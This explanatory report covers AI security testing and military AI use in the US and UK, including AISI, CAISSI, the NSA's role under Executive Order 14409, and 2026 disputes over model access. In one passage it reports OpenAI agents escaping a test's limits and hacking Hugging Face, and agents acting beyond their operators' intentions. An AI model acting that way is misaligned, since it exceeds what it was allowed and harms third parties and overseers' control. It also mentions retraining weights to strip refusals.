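# AI in national defence: the US and UK AI security institutes, military use of AI, and the leakage of models

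## Which terms and organisations does the subject turn on?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in national defence covers two kinds of government work. Public bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom test advanced AI models to learn whether someone could use them to mount cyberattacks or build weapons. The armed forces of both countries also use AI in paperwork, intelligence analysis, targeting and weapons. The testers and the military users mostly work in different organisations under different ministers, but they often handle the same commercial models.

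US law defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition covers both spam filters and missile seekers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "AI" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the same statutory definition, so the two terms cover the same things. AI companies use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field. According to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, the relabelling changed no existing regulation and marks no technical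 milestone. It did rename several offices, and official documents now mix old and new names.

### What a trained model consists of

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a sentence or an image as a list of numbers and passes that list through many layers. A simple layer computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W and b hold adjustable numbers, and f is a fixed operation such as setting negative values to zero. The last layer's output represents a word, a label or a steering command.

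The **weights** are the model's adjustable numbers. They start out random. During training, a program runs examples through the model, measures the error in its output, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold everything the model has learned. Anyone who has them and a short program describing the layers can run the model without its maker. They can also retrain it on new material, including to make it stop refusing dangerous requests.

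Weights matter so much to security because anyone who copies them gets the trained model without repeating the computation used to train it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Engineers estimate that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and that running the model takes about 2 × N operations per token. On those figures, training this model on 15 trillion tokens takes as much computation as processing 45 trillion tokens with the finished model.

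The **algorithm** here means the method used to build a model: the design of its layers, the training procedure and the many small choices that make training succeed. Turning the method into a model still takes data and a great deal of computing power, but a better method yields a better model for the same computing power. Companies publish some of their methods and keep others to themselves. An unpublished method is an algorithmic secret, and someone who obtains the model's weights doesn't automatically learn it.

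The remaining part, training data, lets its holder train a different model or check what an existing one learned from. Much of the data for general text models comes from the public internet. Military data, such as labelled radar returns or drone footage of a particular army's vehicles, is scarcer. Models can memorise fragments of their training data, so a model that an agency has retrained on secret files may need the same protection as the files.

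### Narrow systems, language models and agents

Arguments about "military AI" often treat two technologies with little in common as one. One is narrow machine learning, in which developers train a model for a single job. For example, an image detector on a drone takes a video frame and returns boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a score for how strongly the picture matches. People have usually drawn the boxes on its training pictures by hand. The detector can't summarise a report, and it may miss or mislabel a vehicle if nothing similar appeared in training. Many detectors are small, with only a few million or a few tens of millions of weights, and run on a chip that draws a few watts.

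That makes them suitable for an **edge device**, a computer that must work in the field without a data centre, such as one on a drone or vehicle. Jamming may cut a drone's radio link, and a detector that depended on a distant server would then stop working.

A general-purpose language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A model that does this well enough can translate an intercepted message, draft a contract or write software, without separate training for each. Its makers train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. This breadth worries government testers because a language model might help somebody trying to grow a pathogen, while a truck detector would not. The fact that language models invent facts is little evidence of how well a truck detector works, nor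 does a good detection score show that a chatbot's advice is reliable.

**Frontier models** are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one today. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, adds a fixed category to US policy, the "covered frontier model", which is one that meets a classified threshold of cyber capability. According to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a working group of security agencies and the Treasury writes the secret benchmark, and the National Security Agency (NSA) applies it. Outsiders therefore can't work out for themselves which models the category includes.

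An **agent** is a model that acts through software tools. A controlling program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model produces a command, the program carries it out and feeds back the result, and the loop continues until the task ends or somebody stops it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, describes agents as "capable of autonomous actions". Unlike a chatbot, an agent can delete a file or send a message by mistake before anyone has read the model's output. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) launched an Agent Network with the US command for the Indo-Pacific, with plans to deploy initial targeting agents within a year.

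### From open to proprietary

AI developers differ in how much they release. The most open publish a model's weights, training code and training data, as the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, does with its OLMo models. Outsiders who can pay for the computing can then repeat the training and look for faults in the data.

An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone may download, run and retrain, even if the code and data behind it stay private. Most models loosely called "open source" are open-weight models. NIST lists two Chinese examples from 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from the company Z.ai. A model and its weights can be released separately, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August 2026. Publishing weights is in practice irreversible, because the maker has no technical means of recalling copies. A licence may forbid some uses, but the maker can't see what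 people do with the copies.

With a **proprietary model**, such as Google's Gemini, the maker keeps the weights and others use the model under contract. The maker can watch for misuse as far as the contract allows, and can close an account. The customer gets support and regular improvements but depends on a supplier that may change the model, the price or the terms.

### Where the model runs

People often confuse how open a model is with where it runs. The simplest arrangement is to use the maker's interface, which sends the user's text to servers the maker controls, runs the model there and returns the answer. The weights stay on those servers, and the maker can keep logs or apply extra filters. This is a problem for a defence ministry, because its questions may themselves be secret.

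An agency can instead have a copy of the model placed in a classified cloud, a data centre approved by the government for secret material and often run by a contractor. The agency's questions then stay on government-approved systems. The model may still be proprietary, with access to its weights limited by the contract and technical controls. But the developer's ordinary staff, who lack security clearances, can see little of how people use the model, and somebody has to transfer each update into the classified system.

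The last option is to run the model on one's own hardware, anywhere from a rack of servers at headquarters to an edge device. The model can then run without outside involvement, and no outsider can switch it off. Open-weight models suit this well because the user already has the file. The maker of a proprietary model has to hand over a copy and rely on encryption and the customer's good faith to protect it. Size also limits which hardware can run a model. An 8-billion-weight model compressed to half a byte per weight needs about four gigabytes and fits in a vehicle's computer. A trillion-weight model needs 500 gigabytes at the same compression, far more than most field equipment can hold in working memory.

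Governments sort their networks by the harm that disclosing their data would do. An unclassified network carries routine business and usually connects to the internet through guarded gateways. A classified network carries material marked Secret or Top Secret, and only people with the right clearance may use it. The US military runs the NIPRNet for unclassified traffic and the SIPRNet for material up to Secret. An **air-gapped network** has no connection to the internet. Some classified networks exchange selected data with less secret ones through heavily controlled gateways, so calling every classified network air-gapped, as people often do, is slightly inaccurate. A model on an air-gapped network can't connect to its maker's servers, so its weights have to be stored on that network.

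The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level", and Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but falls below Secret. CDAO launched GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house chat service, with tools cleared for that level. It later listed the service as offering Gemini and xAI's Grok at Level 5 "and above", so the name GenAI.mil alone doesn't establish that a given use is classified. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said the office had gone beyond remote access to commercial tools and had "recreated the entire generative AI experience", according to the defence-technology association AFCEA.

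### The organisations

| Organisation | Country | Parent department | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests advanced models, researches safeguards, informs ministers |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | US | Department of Commerce, within NIST | Tests models for national-security risks, helps write voluntary standards |
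| National Security Agency (NSA), with its AI Security Center | US | Department of Defense | Gathers signals intelligence, protects classified networks; the centre works on defending AI systems |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | UK | Part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, for which the Foreign Secretary is responsible | Advises on cyber defence and helps with serious attacks |
| Super Intelligence Office (SIO, formerly CDAO) | US | Department of Defense | Brings AI into military use |
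| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | US | Department of Defense | Funds high-risk research for future military technology |
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | UK | Ministry of Defence | Provides scientific research and advice for defence and security |
| Defence AI Centre (DAIC) | UK | Ministry of Defence | Supports and spreads AI across the armed forces |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISSI, are civilian bodies that do not command troops, buy weapons or pick targets. AISI, which dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025, is a research organisation in the UK's science ministry. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and took its present name after the Super Intelligence order. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its task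 as leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that could threaten national security, and lists the Department of Defense as one of several outside agencies with which it coordinates. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold.

These bodies are civilian, but they have links to the security services and, in the US, to politicians. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was GCHQ's chief AI officer. The US institute, CAISI, chairs a testing taskforce whose founding members included CDAO and the NSA, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its staff have also been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

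The NSA is an intelligence agency, but it is legally part of the Department of Defense. A model sent to the NSA for testing has therefore gone to the defence establishment, unlike a model sent to CAISI. The NSA set up its AI Security Center to work with industry, universities and other intelligence agencies on defending the country's AI systems. The UK's NCSC is not part of a military department.

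"The Pentagon" here means the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, though a formal change needs an act of Congress. CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, and its existing programmes and partnerships continued, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). One of those programmes is the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that Palantir built. DARPA works much further from daily operations, on technology that may take years to reach a unit, if it does at all.

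Britain divides the work similarly. Dstl does the science, while the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre (DAIC) supplies shared services and expertise so that individual units can adopt AI. The DAIC belongs to the ministry's Digital Function, which has been in the same group as military procurement since 2025 (Ministry of Defence, 2025). Dstl and the DAIC overlap. ITPro's *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research* reported that Dstl and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, set out to create a research centre inside the DAIC. British names also vary. The Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* expands DAIC as "Defence AI and Autonomy Centre".

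## What is the UK AI Security Institute for, and what power does it have?

The company that trains a model knows far more about it than any government does. It holds the weights, the training records and early versions without safeguards, and it can see how customers use the finished product. It also has a financial interest in the result of a safety test, since a bad result can delay a release. Kanishka Narayan (2026), the UK's AI minister, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess their risks.

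Some tests also need secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, a tester has to know which steps amateurs get wrong, and governments don't publish that. Copying a hostile intelligence service's methods in a cyber test requires secret knowledge too. A state can share this knowledge more easily with its own cleared staff than with a foreign company's employees.

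### From Bletchley Park to Munich

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). "Safety" had a broad meaning at the time. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) gives the government's definition as the "prevention and mitigation of harms", whether accidental or deliberate. The institute's founding paper listed societal harms, including biased output, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

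Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 and explained it to Parliament ten days later. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told members that the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and ...". Other parts of his department would deal with those issues. He presented the name as a better fit for what the institute had always done, which slightly overstates the continuity, given the founding paper.

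Kyle also added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, on crimes that AI makes easier. He named fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. He wanted the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed", so its remit covers Chinese open-weight models as well as American proprietary ones.

The institute's remit changed less than its new name suggests, though it clearly no longer covers bias and discrimination. Kyle cited a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that danger might come from the models and not only from people misusing them. The AI Security Institute still lists research on alignment (whether a system behaves as its makers intend) and on how to keep control of a system that doesn't. It also studies how AI might influence people's views, so its work seems to extend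 beyond weapons and crime.

### Partners, money and staff

Kyle named the institute's main partners in government. The military partner is Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The NCSC contributes expertise in cyber defence, and the Home Office works with the institute on crime.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is separate from AISI and smaller. Ministers announced it in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million of public money, about an eighth of what AISI receives in one year. Its purpose is to study how AI affects national security, including how attackers and defenders might use it. It brings together GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, AISI and universities including Oxford and Queen's University Belfast.

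In mid-2026, AISI put its funding at £66 million a year. It had more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million for research grants, and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), gave a higher figure of £80 million in December, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The two numbers may refer to different years. She compared hers with annual AI spending worldwide of more than £2 trillion, which is more than 25,000 times as much. The comparison is a bit unfair, because much of that money buys chips and data centres that a tester doesn't need to match. Bloomberg called AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

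The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). This was on top of £200 million from the previous Spending Review. It is unclear how much of the new money will reach AISI.

AISI's leadership and the ministry above it both changed in 2026. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell have replaced Adam Beaumont, who was interim director earlier in the year. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, became vice-chair in September and also advises the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's website still lists it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology,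 but Narayan, the minister who speaks for it, works in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

### How far the institute serves defence

AISI mostly serves defence by studying threats. If its staff learn that a model can help plan a chemical attack or break into a power company's network, the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies want to know, and Kyle promised to share the research with allies too. AISI's published research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards and the resilience of society, but not building, buying or approving military systems. It is much harder to tell from public accounts how much work AISI does with Dstl, and on what, so a closer military role remains possible.

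Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the industry, objected to the partnership with Dstl as soon as the government announced it. She took it as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, just as the big AI companies were offering their models for national-security work. She warns that the models have security flaws and that an adversary may be able to extract the sensitive data a military user trained them on. If testers working "under the banner of security" check such a model only superficially, the armed forces may take that as clearance to use it. Khlaaf wants the kind of independent evaluation that safety-critical systems get, "insulated from industry partnerships".

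Kyle defended those partnerships, arguing that government can run scientifically informed tests only by working with the companies at the frontier, and that a country has to understand the technology to protect its citizens from it. There is also a practical argument for involving Dstl, which holds much of Britain's expertise in chemical and biological weapons. A civilian institute that refused to work with a defence laboratory would be worse at spotting how AI might help a terrorist.

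Khlaaf's warning about military use was more about what could happen than what had happened. A commander can learn very little about whether a model will work in a headquarters from a test of whether criminals can misuse it, and AISI's public remit doesn't include certifying models for that purpose. An official could still present an AISI result as if it were a certificate. Her point about industry is stronger, because several of the institute's senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the institute can see a new model early only if the company agrees.

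### Access by invitation

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The leading developers voluntarily let it test their models before release, which the institute describes as "privileged access" to how the companies work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in these tests. The companies had their own reason to cooperate, since they got free help from skilled attackers who wanted them to fix the problems.

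The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that AISI "is not a regulator". Companies' cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or hear about an accident, nor does it oblige anyone to act if AISI judges a model dangerous and the company disagrees. AISI can test models after release, as it already does, but by then the public has them too, and nobody can take back an open-weight model.

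### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the US government obstructed AISI's work. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, describing it as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump and the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, met at the United Nations the same day.

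Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

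A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that "they're American companies", and the US had followed this policy with every new frontier model. The second was that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models.

The second reason is serious, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software can find them in American government networks, and officials want to fix them before anyone else, even an ally, looks for them. The NSA was also already applying a secret cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409, so the models had a US review to wait for. But Britain has networks to fix too, and while its testers wait, its defenders know less about the threats they will face. The official didn't explain why the two governments couldn't test at the same time.

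On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This supports the Telegraph's account insofar as testing had resumed, but it does not guarantee access to future models.

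Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which is the gap between the two newspaper reports. The wait for Mythos 5.1 had begun earlier. Seventeen days is still a long time in a year when developers release new models within weeks of each other.

### The October measures and the November letter

The dispute came after other problems with AI agents that summer. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised the incident with Narayan in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Three days later Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had all reported agents acting beyond what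 their operators intended, which is the kind of accident AISI studies.

The measures of 12 October responded mostly to these incidents:

- Government departments would make more use of frontier AI in their cyber defences. Two pilots had already helped them find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.
- The NCSC and AISI would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments normally plan for.
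- Ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported.
- The government would support work on AI verification, meaning ways to check a developer's claims about how it built and tested a system.

None of these gave AISI a right to see a model. Narayan's message to the companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", was a request.

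AISI's directors then took a larger worry to the Prime Minister. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could one day build more capable AI with no human involved (recursive self-improvement). Though "highly uncertain", they believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", a conclusion Burnham read to a parliamentary committee the next day.

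The directors were firmer about the present. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable evidence these methods will be good enough for much more capable models. The article also attributes to the letter the claim that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations. The attribution matters a little because the directors' caution about self-improvement is part of what makes the letter credible.

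Burnham answered with four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to reach while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. And the public must have grounds to trust that AI is a force for good, with the models kept away from bad actors. He asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its testing skills to companies and other countries. This gives the institute a new diplomatic role, but it still can't compel anyone to cooperate.

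### The argument over legal powers

Parliament has been pressing for stronger regulation of AI. In September members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The same month the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised the lack of a single body to coordinate AI regulation. *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs published on 18 November, goes furthest on AISI. It lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, of mandatory incident reporting, and of any power to restrict or halt a deployment. It also calls for stronger safeguards before an irreversible release, which chiefly means the release of open weights.

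The government may have begun to fill some of these gaps indirectly, through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tabled on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), a hostile commentator, reads it as far broader in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. In her account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, order them to test their models and punish those that refuse. She says the powers would cover a developer if, for example, an energy company's use of its model made it a critical supplier.

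Even on Smith's reading, the power would fall well short of a general duty to show AISI every new model before release, because it applies to suppliers that an essential service depends on. The Commons took up the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). At the end of the month, Burnham's office was still promising to pass the Bill.

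Smith mainly fears that developers will respond by keeping their best models out of Britain, which has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own. Defenders need those models to find and fix flaws as fast as attackers can exploit them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the European Union. The gap is some evidence that regulation reduces access. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so such laws can't fully explain why releases are delayed or withheld.

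At the Doha Forum on 5 December, Metreweli called for developers to give independent researchers access to their models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release, and compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that because the companies are in the United States and China, a British law would do little to slow them and might deprive Britain of the technology it needs to defend itself. Business Quarter reports that the government would rather seek international agreement first, though Burnham has kept open the option of acting before the talks end.

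Reynolds has a point about leverage. Had AISI held a legal right to test Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic would have faced a British demand and a contrary request from its own government, and would presumably have followed the latter. Britain could then only have barred the model from its market, where it wasn't available anyway. But voluntary access failed in the same weeks, even though Britain had no law that could have provoked anyone. A statute would probably help most in a more ordinary case, where the US government has no objection and a company finds it inconvenient to wait for the testers.

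Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on early access. Institutes and evaluators in several countries, including the US, already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry's standard. They think AISI could also act as an honest broker in AI verification, because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Some of this would need a wider mandate from ministers, and they warn against spreading a technical staff of this size too thinly.

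## Who tests AI models for the US government, and under what rules?

Two US bodies test commercial AI models for threats to national security. CAISSI runs mostly unclassified tests under voluntary agreements with companies. The NSA assesses how good models are at hacking, using criteria it keeps secret. CAISSI has tested models for longer, but since June 2026 the NSA has had the more important decision to make.

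### From the Safety Institute to CAISSI

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025 but kept the institute. In June 2025 his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

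Lutnick gave his reasons in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, saying that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security for too long and that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. The complaint is slightly odd because the institute couldn't regulate anyone and needed a company's consent to test its unreleased models. But voluntary standards can put pressure on companies if customers or courts come to expect them.

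The mission he set concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Much of it concerns foreign models. CAISI is to assess how capable adversaries' systems are, who is adopting them, and whether they contain backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a system. It is also to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift in US policy from AI safety, such as building human values into a model, towards security.

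The mission on CAISSI's page today is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". That mission makes one office the industry's main contact in government, its advocate overseas and the tester of its products. Axios had expected the refounded centre to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but found that it kept testing.

Its leadership has been much less steady. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was director for four days in April 2026 before officials reportedly forced him out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the centre's acting head since then. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August that many people attributed Burns's removal to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

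The centre is also short of money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the centre into law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

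### The taskforce and the company agreements

The institute is a small civilian office and can't judge on its own whether a model's advice on nuclear material is correct. The experts who can are spread across the government, and much of what they know is secret. So in November 2024 the institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The founding members from the Pentagon were the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The others were the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy with ten national laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security, whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian networks.

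Members of the taskforce develop tests and assess risks together, and attack models to find weaknesses. Their work ranges from radiological, chemical and biological security to critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities", so it extends beyond terrorism and crime. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST.

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. In the first agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic promised access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements left out other frontier companies and didn't require anyone to publish results.

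Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testing this version shows what a criminal could obtain by getting past the safeguards. For example, a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to give detailed information about them. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and staff from other agencies may take part and report back through TRAINS. So although the evaluations CAISI leads are unclassified, other work on the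 models companies hand over may be classified.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what happens when a model does badly. NIST mentions "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the company decides what to do. In his letter, Khanna cites press reports that CAISI had taken down documents about the agreements, and asks Lutnick why.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its third section, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure for models with strong hacking abilities and gave officials 60 days to build it:

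1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability and a threshold on it. They consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director.
2. The director of the NSA determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Pentagon.
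3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners. The public may have to wait longer, because the partners get access first. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* mentions an earlier draft with a 90-day window.

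The order doesn't define trusted partners, so nobody outside government can say exactly who counts as one. An earlier section gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that might receive covered models "where appropriate". These examples hint at the kind of organisation Trump's officials had in mind, but a particular hospital still can't check whether it qualifies.

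The order states explicitly that this section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. But Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, objects that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all". He argues that a company can refuse to hand over its model but can neither see nor contest the benchmark used to label it. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that officials have to share their assessment with the developer only "as appropriate".

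Koopman is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test as any other customer could. His point is weaker for an unreleased model, because the NSA would usually need the developer's help to test it. The label also creates no legal duty by itself. But a company that thinks the NSA is wrong has little recourse, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

The Congressional Research Service warns that a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the danger. The order also provided no new money.

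### The NSA's several jobs

The order is unclear about what the NSA's director decides. It says the director makes "such a determination" just after a passage about setting the threshold, so the phrase could refer to the threshold, to the verdict on each model, or to both. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, reads it as both in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It objects that an agency that both writes and applies the standard has nobody with the right expertise to catch its errors.

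There is a good reason to give the NSA the job anyway. It knows better than any civilian office how states break into networks, and a benchmark designed without that knowledge might miss models' most dangerous abilities. Even Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator who defended CAISSI in a June letter to the White House, called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class".

A more awkward problem is that the NSA has long both protected American classified networks and spied on foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful for both. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review period gives agencies time to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses. If a model found a flaw in a widely used operating system during those 30 days, the NSA could report it to the manufacturer for repair, or keep it secret and use it for spying.

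The order favours fixing flaws. It sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, to find them, confirm them and distribute patches. It also makes the government's access to a model subject to "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure. The detailed framework, which is secret, determines how strict those limits are.

The NSA's AI Security Center gets its role from National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued three days after the order. The order itself doesn't mention the centre. Through the centre, the NSA is to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI technology, alongside the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. This may include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical support. The centre's work helps stop attackers from getting at models or the machines that run them,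 and is separate from the benchmark, which measures what an attacker could do with a model.

Government testing adds a little to that second problem. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would create a tempting target for hackers. The centre's advice is therefore as relevant to the testers as to the companies.

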